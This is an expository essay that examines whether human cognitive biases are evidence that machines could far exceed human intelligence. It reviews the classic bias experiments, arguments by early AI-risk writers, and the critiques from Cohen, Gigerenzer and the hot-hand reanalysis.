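# Human cognitive biases as evidence that intelligence far above the human level is possible

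## Cognitive biases, norms of reasoning and the idea of headroom

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated norm of good reasoning. Psychologists have catalogued such biases since the early 1970s, mostly by giving people short problems about probability or choice and comparing their answers with what logic or mathematics requires. The headroom argument, made by some early writers on the risks of artificial intelligence, is that human reasoning goes wrong so often and so predictably that people probably sit near the bottom of the range of possible intelligence, and machines could far surpass them.

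Most of the catalogue of biases grew out of work that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people cope with uncertain questions with a few heuristics, simple rules for judging or choosing that use only part of the available information. In their opening example, people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some merit, since distant things do look blurrier, but it leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. These predictable errors are the bias that comes with relying on the heuristic.

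Bias in this sense is different from plain ignorance. Someone who draws ten balls from an urn of seventy white and thirty red will often guess the mix wrong, but as Bensinger notes in *Biases*, an introduction to a collection of essays on rationality, such guesses are right on average and improve with more draws. A cognitive bias pushes the errors the same way each time. (Statistical bias, a property of estimators, is another thing again, despite the name.)

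An experimenter needs a standard, called a norm, to judge an answer right or wrong. Logic determines which conclusions follow from which premises. Probability theory governs how a person's degrees of belief must fit together and how they should change with new evidence. Under expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest average value, weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Psychologists still dispute whether these norms suit every question that experimenters have used them to score.

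Using probability theory this way is difficult because nobody can look up the correct probability that a stranger works in a bank. People who know different things can justifiably give different numbers, as Tversky and Kahneman (1983) acknowledge in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, and for most events the theory only restricts how the numbers relate to one another. So they looked for problems where the relation between two answers was enough to show a mistake.

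### The conjunction fallacy

The best known of these problems is about a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she studied philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement?

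Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If a hundred women fit the description and five of them are tellers, at most five can be feminist tellers. In general, for any events A and B,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B),$$

whatever the two events are and whether or not they have anything to do with each other. Tversky and Kahneman put the two options to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

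They had first used a subtler version, in which people ranked eight statements by probability, including the two above. Training made little difference to the error rate on Linda, which was 89% among undergraduates with no statistics and 85% among doctoral students in decision science. Their favoured explanation was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a model or stereotype. A separate group ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and the average rankings for resemblance and probability correlated at .98.

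They then tried what they called a series of "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the rule. The error rate fell to 56% when they asked 60 people which statement they would bet on if a winning bet paid $10. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the two statements side by side, 36% still made the error. Practising physicians, asked to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, ranked a combination of symptoms above the less likely symptom in it 91% of the time on average.

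The error has persisted, though its frequency varies a good deal with the material. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) describes an experiment by Fisk and Slattery in which a lone player had to draw a blue chip from a bag, while a team of two won only if both members drew blue. One team member held a bag identical to the lone player's, so the team could never be the better bet. Only 9% of adults backed the team when the lone player had good odds, and 29% did so when the odds were poor. Most adults therefore get it right when the problem uses plain numbers and no character sketch. In Marshall and Meins's own three studies, adults who made errors with the chips also tended to make errors with descriptions of people, which suggests that the two errors have something in common.

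### Neglect of base rates

A base rate is how common something is in the relevant population, before considering the particular case. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 physicians and students at Harvard Medical School this question: A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. If someone tests positive and you know nothing else about them, what is the chance that they have the disease?

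The norm is Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with the strength of the evidence. Write D for having the disease and + for a positive result, and suppose that the test detects every real case:

$$P(D \mid +) = \frac{P(+ \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(+ \mid D)\,P(D) + P(+ \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)} = \frac{1 \times 0.001}{1 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.02$$

It is easier to see with whole people. Among 1,000 people one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people test positive as well, so a positive result means the disease in roughly one case out of 51. (The original question did not state how many real cases the test detects, but this does not rescue the other answers. If it misses some, the chance falls below 2%.)

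*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports that almost half of the Harvard group answered 95%, eleven of the 60 answered 2%, and the average answer was 56%. Subtracting the false positive rate from 100 gives 95%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) notes that this answer appears to leave out the rarity of the disease altogether. A generation later, another Harvard team repeated the question word for word. *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* (Science News, 2014) reported that 14 of 61 got it right and that 95% was again the most common answer.

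People can use base rates correctly when they have no other information. In an earlier experiment that Tversky and Kahneman recount, subjects heard that a group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or the reverse. When asked how likely it was that a member they knew nothing about was an engineer, they correctly answered 70% or 30%. Then they read a sketch of a man named Dick, who was 30, married, able and well liked. None of this bears on whether he was an engineer or a lawyer, yet subjects now ignored the base rate and answered 50% whichever mix they had heard about.

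The kind of base rate also matters. In another problem, a city's cabs are 15% blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab in a hit-and-run accident as blue. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the cab was blue is 41%, but the typical answer is 80%. Tversky and Kahneman then changed one line to say that the two cab companies were equal in size but blue cabs accounted for 15% of cab accidents. The median answer dropped to 60%, even though the arithmetic is the same. Presumably people now saw a reason for the number, that the other company's drivers were more reckless, and so gave it some weight.

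### Anchoring

In the third example, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. Subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The number carried no information about the United Nations, so on any sensible norm it should not have affected their estimates. Yet Tversky and Kahneman report a median estimate of 25% in the group that started from 10, and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The proposed mechanism, anchoring, is that people start from whatever figure is at hand and adjust it too little.

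They found the same pattern when people produced the starting point themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first few multiplications give larger results in the descending version, and both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

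Attempts to replicate anchoring, reviewed in the blog post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, have had mixed results. Many Labs, a collaboration that reran well-known psychology experiments, confirmed the effect on factual estimates with about 5,000 people. In two other experiments, participants watched dice being rolled to produce a starting number, then named the price at which they would sell something. The number had no detectable effect on their prices. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) likewise describes the classic results on estimation as robust and those on preferences as inconsistent. It is therefore safe to say that a suggested figure shifts people's estimates of facts they do not know. It is less certain that an openly random figure, like the one in the wheel study, has this effect, because in most of the successful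 replications people could have taken the figure for a hint.

Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists of a rival school argue that heuristics work well in the right environment, and that we should judge a heuristic by how well it works where people use it. This view is called ecological rationality. On this view, many laboratory errors occur because experiments take heuristics out of that environment, for instance by giving people percentages when experience would give them counts of cases.

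### Headroom and three gaps

Headroom is the distance between human performance and the best performance attainable on a task or range of tasks. The bias experiments recorded whether answers obeyed a norm, which is different from measuring headroom because a person can obey the norm and still perform badly. Tversky and Kahneman themselves give the example of a gambler who believes that tails becomes more likely after every run of heads. The gambler's probabilities may be consistent with one another, but they are useless for predicting coin tosses.

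"Attainable" is also a slippery word, because it leaves open who is to attain the performance and with what. At least three distances hide behind it:

- The *ideal gap* runs from people to an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation, free to draw on every observation on record.
- The *same-information gap* runs from people to the best use of the information those people actually had. It corresponds to what Bensinger means by rationality, "doing the best you can with what you've got".
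- The *machine gap* runs from people to a machine that someone can build, with finite hardware but possibly with far more data than any person reads.

A made-up weather forecaster shows how far these can differ. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and the forecaster has only a barometer, which falls on 40% of days. Rain follows 60% of those falls and 10% of the days without one, so the barometer falls before 80% of wet days. The forecaster neglects the base rate, just as the Harvard physicians did, and announces an 80% chance of rain after a fall and 20% otherwise.

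A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) and average over many days, so that lower is better. If the right probability given the evidence is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected penalty is

$$(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p).$$

The first term is the error caused by bad reasoning, and the second is the error that remains however well anyone reasons from that evidence. Now suppose a machine with satellite pictures can give well-calibrated forecasts of 90% or 10% each day, and the ideal reasoner can give well-calibrated forecasts of 95% or 5%.

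| Who forecasts | Evidence | Chance of rain stated | Average penalty | Gain over the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | barometer | 80% or 20% | 0.172 | |
| Best use of the same information | barometer | 60% or 10% | 0.150 | 0.022 |
| A buildable machine | satellite pictures | 90% or 10% | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| The ideal reasoner | everything on record | 95% or 5% | 0.048 | 0.124 |

Removing the forecaster's bias completely would gain 0.022. The satellite pictures would add another 0.060, nearly three times as much. The machine gap in this town is therefore large, and most of it does not come from cognitive bias. The order of the gaps would be different under different assumptions. For example, a crude machine might do worse than the person, which would make the machine gap negative. In chess, both players can see the whole board, so the ideal gap and the same-information gap are equal,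 and a player lacks only computation.

If nothing on record bears on whether it will rain on a day three weeks ahead, the best forecast is the 30% base rate, which carries a penalty of 0.21. A person who knows the local climate does exactly as well as the ideal reasoner, so all three gaps are zero. The remaining penalty is irreducible uncertainty, the error left in a prediction however well one uses the available information.

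The classic experiments bear more directly on the same-information gap than on the other two, because they held the evidence fixed and looked at what people made of it. Even so, a bias on its own shows that the gap exists but gives little idea of its size. By the formula above, stating 80% where 60% is right adds 0.04 to the expected penalty on that day. Answering 95% to the screening question, where 2% is right, adds about 0.87, more than twenty times as much, although the mistake in reasoning is the same.

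## The argument as early writers on AI risk made it

In the strong form of the headroom argument, the catalogue of human biases is evidence that people are near the bottom of the range of possible intelligence. In the modest form, freedom from bias is one advantage a machine could have over a person, along with greater speed, more memory and the ability to copy itself. The modest form could be true even if biases did people very little harm.

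Most early writers on AI risk made only the modest claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), came closest to the strong claim in a 2008 essay, but he devoted only one sentence of it to the biases.

### One advantage among several

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, proposed a theory of what parts a general intelligence needs and how they fit together. Towards the end, he asked readers to consider what advantages "minds in general" might have over human ones, and to leave open whether anyone could achieve them. He framed the question this way because the field of AI had disappointed so often that it seemed audacious to predict advantages for machines nobody had built. He expected some advantages because the human mind, seen from evolutionary psychology,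 has "surprising flaws to match its surprising strengths".

None of the ten entries in the list that follows is about errors of probability or logic. They include new senses (such as one for computer code), the ability to add hardware, closer merging of several minds, and long chains of simple steps at speeds that neurons cannot match. The entry closest to a bias is "freedom from evolutionary misoptimizations". Yudkowsky defines a misoptimization as a feature that helped people's ancestors reproduce but now conflicts with people's stated goals. He writes that if people could edit their own source code, they would enjoy the treadmill and turn down their boredom when doing their taxes. These are faults of motivation, since someone who dreads the treadmill may still have accurate beliefs about exercise.

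Elsewhere he lists things that computer programs already did better than people. One of them concerns something closer to a reasoning error, since programs do not make the mistakes that people make when they are distracted or their short-term memory overflows. But he immediately warns that a real AI would not necessarily inherit such advantages, because it would consist of programs roughly as a human consists of cells, and we would not expect a human to have the typical traits of a single-celled amoeba.

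He was also more respectful of the brain in this paper than his later reputation might suggest. He thought that evolution had probably put more design effort into the brain's simpler levels than any programming team could, and he called humans "proven software". He advised anyone tidying up the human design to do so nervously, because features that look pointless usually serve a purpose.

Reasoning got its own entry nine years later. Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), a chapter of an online book by a writer who went on to direct the same institute, names five ways in which an AI could surpass people:

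- speed, since nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, and a machine can pass them along about four million times faster;
- serial depth, since the brain cannot quickly do any computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence;
- computational resources, since a skull limits the size of a brain, while an AI could fill a building;
- rationality;
- access to its own workings, and the ability to edit them.

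Muehlhauser wrote that human brains "do nothing like optimal belief formation or goal achievement". He argued that engineers could instead design a machine from the start to approximate the ideal, which is to update beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the action with the highest expected utility. He added that this was already a leading approach to designing artificial agents.

He also held the conclusion of the strong form, that the human level is not a natural plateau and there is a great deal of room above it. He explained where human intelligence happened to stop by the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal, and did not argue from biases. Even without rationality, the other four entries on his list support the same conclusion.

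Biases did influence how Muehlhauser came to the subject. In an earlier chapter, *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, he calls his understanding of rationality the main reason he takes the problems of machine superintelligence seriously. The same may well be true of others who came to AI risk through the same blogs. This explains their interest in the subject, but it is not yet an argument about where humans stand on a scale of intelligence. His 2012 paper with Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, again lists improved rationality as one machine advantage among several, including greater computing resources and ease of copying.

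### Sotala's three handicaps

Kaj Sotala (2012) gives the fullest version of the modest form in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. In this paper, a digital mind is either an artificial general intelligence or an upload, a hypothetical copy of a human mind running on a computer. An advantage is anything that may help such minds gain more power than humans to achieve their goals, and Sotala sorts the advantages into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps. The last group includes the biases, which Sotala divides into three kinds.

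Some biases come from limited computation, or from assumptions that no longer hold in the modern world. People asked how much a company will have grown in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. This often works, but it ignores reasons growth might slow. Sotala cites a finding by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias (the feeling, after an event, of having known it all along). If so, limits on computation probably cause at least some of the flaws. Sotala grants that some biases may be the best a brain can do with its resources, but replies that a digital mind could have more resources.

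Human-centric biases are errors in thinking about minds that are not human. The evidence is an experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, which Yudkowsky (2006) describes in a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. People who firmly believed that God can be in many places at once read stories about God, then retold them as if God were in one place doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They also gave it human limits, though less often. This bias is a handicap mainly when people have to predict what machines will do. Sotala notes that machines may likewise misjudge people.

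The remaining handicap is socially motivated cognition. People may have evolved to hold socially useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. Someone who overrates their own chance of success may find it easier to recruit allies. People may also have evolved to justify their first emotional reaction with respectable reasons and rarely question it. If this tendency is strong enough, Sotala writes, a mind without it "could be immensely more effective at reaching the correct theories". This is the largest benefit claimed in these lists for losing a bias, but the paper does not establish whether the tendency is strong enough to produce it.

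Sotala also writes that an artificial general intelligence "might never have the biases in the first place", while an upload would have to edit them out. According to the paper, how much either would gain depends on how fast hardware improves and how easy minds are to modify.

Neither Muehlhauser nor Sotala estimates how much a mind would gain by losing a bias, though both give numbers for other things. Muehlhauser gives the factor of four million. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year, and cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with better algorithms contributing a factor of roughly 43,000. A reader could accept every entry on both lists and still think that freedom from bias matters very little compared with faster hardware and better algorithms.

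### Einstein, the village idiot and a hint

The strong form of the argument depends on a picture of the whole range of intelligence with people near one end, and Yudkowsky supplied one. In the 2006 chapter, he wrote that everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into "a small dot" on the range from amoeba to human. He also called biases "settled science" in that chapter, but he used them differently, as a reason for readers to be careful. He urged people to first read his companion chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, on the grounds that many biases get worse when information is sparse and the problem is hard.

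Yudkowsky combined the picture with the biases two years later in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), which is now part of the essay collection that Bensinger introduced. In his lectures, he would draw the scale of intelligence as it appears in daily life, a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Then he would draw the scale he thought relevant to AI, where the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are close together at the left and the line continues to the right. At a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist Yudkowsky had admired since childhood, saw the drawing and objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

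Yudkowsky justifies the drawing by anatomy, and his argument does not yet involve biases. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few small genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a noticeably different design. At the far right of the line he put planet-sized brains and galactic minds from science fiction, and he admitted that this was generalising from fiction.

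Yudkowsky remarks that evolution shaped people to chase deer and then to argue cleverly for a larger share of the meat, and that it is amazing Einstein did physics with such a brain. On how poorly evolution designed that brain, he writes that "All the biases we have discussed here should at least be a hint." His second hint is that a person needs full concentration and trillions of synapses to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

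This is the closest any of these writers came to the strong form of the argument, but it is weaker than it may look. Yudkowsky treats the biases as a hint of poor design, but he does not say how much better a good design would do or use the biases to decide where people belong on the line. A reader can easily combine the two halves of the essay and conclude that, because the brain is badly made, well-made minds must lie a long way to the right, but Yudkowsky does not draw that conclusion himself. The multiplication example is arguably better evidence for it than the biases are, since a pocket calculator shows exactly how far a different design can outdo the brain at that task. However, multiplication is only one task, and being slow at it is not a bias.

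Readers noticed some of the gaps within days. One commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog that published the essay, accepted the order of the creatures on the line but asked what the line measured, and whether Einstein was 20% smarter than the commenter, three times smarter or ten times smarter. Anna Salamon distinguished two scales. On a scale of the design effort needed to make a mind, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is plainly far larger than the gap between any two humans. She found this less obvious on a scale of what a mind can accomplish. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, though he doubted that the two scales would differ as much as the commenters thought. The distinction matters for the strong form because a bias is a failure in what a mind accomplishes, while Yudkowsky had drawn his line on the scale of design effort.

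Another commenter objected that no mind can track everything in its surroundings, so every mind needs shortcuts, or "heuristics and biases", to predict anything. The idea that biases might be necessary rather than a defect was therefore part of the discussion from the beginning.

### Arguments that reach the same conclusion without biases

These writers relied more on another reason for placing humans low on the scale, which is that humans were merely the first species to become clever enough for civilisation. Yudkowsky made this point in 2002. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) makes it too, calling humans "the first and possibly dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization". The paper mentions biases only as something that distorts people's thinking about catastrophes.

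The best-known version is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted on the site organism.earth, he writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". His reason is that humans filled the niche because they got there first, not because they were well adapted to it. Although the remark sounds like the strong form of the argument, it is based on evolution, and someone could accept it without knowing about the research on cognitive biases.

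Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its online supplement includes an essay, *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, which grants that human problem-solving is far from perfect. Cognitive biases would fit naturally here, but the essay does not mention them. Its example is chess, where machines have reached levels that unaided people cannot. The essay also argues that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play nothing else, whereas a variant of the algorithm that mastered the board game Go broke records in chess and could also learn Atari video games.

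They may not have given up the older argument. According to the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 1*, the book's first chapter takes up whether machines can become smarter than humans and whether intelligence has a practical ceiling. Still, the choice of example makes sense, because a program that beats every human player lets us measure the gap between machines and humans in chess directly, without inferring it from human mistakes. Yudkowsky had far fewer such programs to point to in 2008.

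### Hanson's summary of the advocates' case

The clearest statement that people used biases as evidence for powerful AI comes from an opponent. The economist Robin Hanson had argued at length with Yudkowsky about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it took over the world within days or months. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he summed up the other side's case in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted as *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Advocates of this scenario, Hanson writes, point out four facts about humans:

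- they can do many mental tasks;
- they beat the other primates;
- they have a common IQ factor, meaning that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others;
- they display many reasoning biases.

The four facts are meant to support the claim that some powerful set of innovations in the basic design of AI is waiting to be discovered, and that one team could find it first and keep it secret for long enough. This is narrower than the claim that there is large headroom. Hanson does not explain how biases bear on it. Presumably a mind with so many faults must have a poor design, so a better one would bring a sudden jump in ability. But headroom could be enormous without any such secret. Machines might surpass people through thousands of small improvements spread over many companies, and most of Hanson's fifteen replies would not count against that possibility.

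Two of his replies concern biases directly. He says that many human "biases" are useful adaptations to a complicated social life, and he expects very smart AI to still have many biases of its own. In a third reply, he says that humans are bad at most mental tasks that did not matter to their ancestors, and so concedes that there is a lot of room for improvement in those tasks.

Hanson's summary needs some caution because he was describing a view that he compared to the plot of a super-villain comic, and the passage names nobody who cites biases in this way. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites do not support such flat assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed. But Muehlhauser also considered Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the scenario, and the fourth fact resembles Yudkowsky's hint. Biases were probably a familiar supporting point in these debates, one that people made more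 often in passing than in full.

### The strong form in four premises

Since nobody in this literature set the strong form out step by step, any full statement of it is a reconstruction. It needs at least these premises:

1. The departures from norms that psychologists have recorded are real errors.
2. They show that the human mind has a poor design, and not that it is well adapted to an environment or to limits on time and brain tissue.
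3. Machines could be free of them.
4. Freedom from them would bring large gains across many domains.

The conclusion is that people are near the bottom of the range of possible general intelligence, and that machines could far surpass them.

Suppose first that people's departures from the experimenters' norm are not errors, because the norm did not fit the question people thought they were answering. Then people lost nothing by answering as they did, and a machine that gave the experimenters' preferred answer would gain nothing. Even a long list of such cases would be evidence only about how psychologists score answers, not about how far intelligence could exceed the human level.

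Real errors can still be part of a good design. A hiker who jumps back from anything on the path that looks like a snake may be wrong nineteen times in twenty, but each jump takes only a second and a bite could mean a week in hospital, so curing this "bias" would leave the hiker worse off. Similarly, a chess player with three minutes left on the clock plays worse moves than the same player would with three hours, but these mistakes do not reveal a fault in how the player thinks. A faster machine might well win the game because of its speed. That is the argument from hardware, which could already be made without the player's mistakes and gains no support from them. The strong form therefore has to claim poor design, the one premise that Yudkowsky's "hint" supports directly.

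If machines could not be free of the errors, the experiments would show only that people fall short of an ideal reasoner. People may fall far short of that ideal even where machines could do only slightly better than people. Machines might share our errors because any finite mind that learns from limited data might need shortcuts much like ours, or because they might pick up the errors from human teachers. Sotala says only that an artificial mind "might" never have the biases.

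The argument depends most on its last premise, which these writers defended least. Correcting a real and avoidable error may gain very little, as with the forecaster and the barometer. The gains must also extend across many domains, because the conclusion is about general intelligence. A calculator makes no arithmetic errors, but nobody thinks it is smarter than Einstein. The gains must also be large on the scale of Yudkowsky's drawing, where the whole distance from the village idiot to Einstein is small. Some people already answer the Linda problem correctly, and they are recognisably the same kind of creature as those who do not. If curing every bias only turned an average person into a careful statistician, that would show that people are well below their own potential, but not that they are near the bottom of what is possible.

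Sotala comes closest to defending this premise, citing Stanovich's examples of faulty reasoning leading people to make bad investments, imprison the innocent, and fall for scams large enough to wreck a national economy. These examples show that biases do serious harm to society, but mistakes that a slightly more careful person would have avoided can also do serious harm.

Refuting one of the premises would remove biases as evidence for intelligence far above the human level, but it would not affect the arguments from hardware and evolution or show that people are near the top of the range. The modest form of the argument would also largely survive, since it requires only that some biases are real handicaps, that some machines could lack them, and that lacking them would be useful. It does not require the human mind to be poorly designed, because a shortcut that suits a brain may still be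 a handicap in competition with a machine that can do the full calculation.

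## Whether the laboratory errors are errors

The headroom argument works only if people were wrong when they departed from the psychologists' norms. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show people to be irrational. Gigerenzer later argued, more modestly, that experimenters had often picked the wrong norm for the question they asked. Cohen's argument probably fails, but Gigerenzer's holds for some of the catalogued biases.

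### Cohen's argument from intuition

Cohen asked how anyone establishes a norm of reasoning in the first place. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out his argument in roughly these steps:

1. The evidence for a norm consists of people's intuitions about whether particular inferences are good ones.
2. A norm is the simplest set of principles that fits most of those intuitions. It may leave a few exceptions, as the gas laws in physics do. (Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium.)
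3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason, their "competence", has to start from the same intuitions and tidy them up in the same way.
4. The two theories are therefore identical, and people's competence cannot fall short of the norm.

Cohen accepted that people make mistakes, but he attributed them to performance, meaning lapses of attention, failures of memory and similar causes. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired, for example, still knows the grammar.

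Stich replies that Cohen assumes everyone has the same competence. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, and people may well differ in their principles of reasoning too. If they do, Cohen's method produces several norms, and he has to say which is correct. He could say that each person's norm is right for that person, but then someone with stupid principles would reason well by following them. He could side with the majority, but most people seem to overlook regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. We do not conclude that overlooking it is correct. Stich thinks that in practice we defer to experts in the relevant kind of reasoning.

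Some of the errors also look like more than lapses. In the selection task, which Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird studied, people see four cards, each with one half masked. Two cards show their left halves, one with a circle and one without. The other two show their right halves, also one with a circle and one without. People are asked which cards they must unmask to learn whether, on these four cards, a circle on the left always goes with a circle on the right. Only the card with a circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right could break the rule. Five of 128 university students named those two cards.

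The experimenters then had some of the students who had asked to see only the circle on the left unmask both crucial cards. Many agreed that the second card made the rule false, but still insisted that they had not needed to see it. Yet when the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly. Cohen could take the envelope result as a sign of a sound ability that the cards failed to bring out, but the students' insistence is harder to explain as a slip.

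The headroom argument is in any case compatible with Cohen's conclusion. Even if every human error were a failure of performance, there could still be a great many errors. Someone who understands long multiplication perfectly but keeps forgetting to carry gets the wrong total, and a machine that never forgets will do better.

### Gigerenzer against Kahneman and Tversky

The two camps debated this in a single issue of *Psychological Review* in 1996. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) objected to the norms because some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events. On that view, there is no probability that Linda is a bank teller. He also objected that the experimenters chose a rule first and then wrote a story around it, as if the story made no difference to the right answer.

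The first objection is fairly weak. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) pointed out that nearly everyone agrees a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, even if no one can put a number on either probability. They called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism" and asked whether it would not be a mistake to give a probability of .99 both to an event and to its opposite. The label was probably unfair, because according to the abstract of *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, Gigerenzer does not deny that norms for single cases exist and objects only that the bias researchers assumed their own norms dogmatically.

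His objection about the story is much better. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean plausible, or well supported by the evidence. People may also read one option in light of the other. Gigerenzer reports that in several studies, about 20 to 50% of people took "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, presumably because the other option says that she is. These people are comparing two groups that do not overlap, so the conjunction rule does not determine which is larger. If they choose the feminist bank teller, experimenters count the answer as a fallacy, even though working out what a speaker must have meant is a skill.

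Both sides accepted that wording matters a great deal. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves asked people to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. When people answered in percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they answered in numbers of men out of 100, 25% did. Gigerenzer thought such results were a reason to stop talking about fallacies and build exact models of how people reason. Kahneman and Tversky thought that counting simply made it easier to notice that one group was part of the other. They compared this to a visual illusion that disappears when someone draws a frame around it.

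They then made their best point by asking one group of Stanford students how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, and a different group how many were bank tellers and active feminists. The median answer was in the range 13 to 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers.

This is difficult to explain as a misreading. The students who estimated the number of tellers never saw the feminist option, so nothing prompted them to take "bank tellers" as "bank tellers who are not feminists". They also could not have misunderstood the word "probable", because it did not appear. Gigerenzer answered that no student had contradicted themselves, since none gave both estimates. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to arguing that a trial cannot show one drug to be better than another if no patient took both.

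Gigerenzer is right on the narrow matter of consistency. But the headroom argument is about how well people do, and the comparison counts against them. Students got one of the two questions at random, and the typical estimate was higher for feminist tellers than for tellers. There cannot be more feminist tellers than tellers, so at least one group's typical estimate was wrong. The groups were small, 33 and 31 students, but the difference was large.

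### The hot hand

In one well-known case the researchers' norm was mistaken. Basketball fans and players believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots in a row is more likely than usual to make the next one. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky tested this in 1985 and found no sign of it. Psychologists came to class the belief as an illusion, and Kahneman and Tversky cited it in 1996 as an error that persists however much basketball people watch.

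The test looked at the shots each player took straight after a run of hits and worked out what share of them went in. For a player with no hot hand, it seems obvious that this share should on average equal the player's usual rate. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that it should be lower. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show why. Write down every flip that comes directly after a head, and work out what share of those flips are heads:

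| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them have at least one flip to write down. The expected share is therefore

$$\frac{0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} + 1}{6} = \frac{5}{12},$$

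which is less than 1/2. The coin has no memory. The middle column contains eight flips and four of them are heads, so anyone who pooled the flips from all the sequences would get exactly one half. But the average of the shares gives each sequence the same weight, and heads are bunched in the sequences that have more flips to write down. HHH supplies two heads and counts no more than HTH, which supplies a single tail.

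The shortfall is smaller in longer sequences and larger after longer runs. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only about 35%. A player who usually makes half of his shots, and half of those that follow a run of hits, is therefore doing better after a run than a coin would.

When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the 1985 analysis for this, its conclusion reversed. They report "significant evidence of streak shooting, with large effect sizes", and say that two replications had the same flaw and also reverse when corrected. They concluded that the hot hand is real and that belief in it is not an illusion, though fans may still believe in it too strongly or see it where it is absent. The size of the effect is less settled than these results suggest. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) argues that measuring it well would take much larger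 sets of shooting data.

So for about thirty years psychologists counted a reasonable belief as a bias. This doesn't reflect well on human reasoning, though, because Miller and Sanjurjo found that nearly all the researchers and students they asked expected the share to be one half. The error about streaks was real and widespread, but psychologists had attributed it to the wrong people. The case is also a problem for Stich's advice to defer to experts, at least when the experts haven't checked their calculations.

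### Do abler people give the textbook answer?

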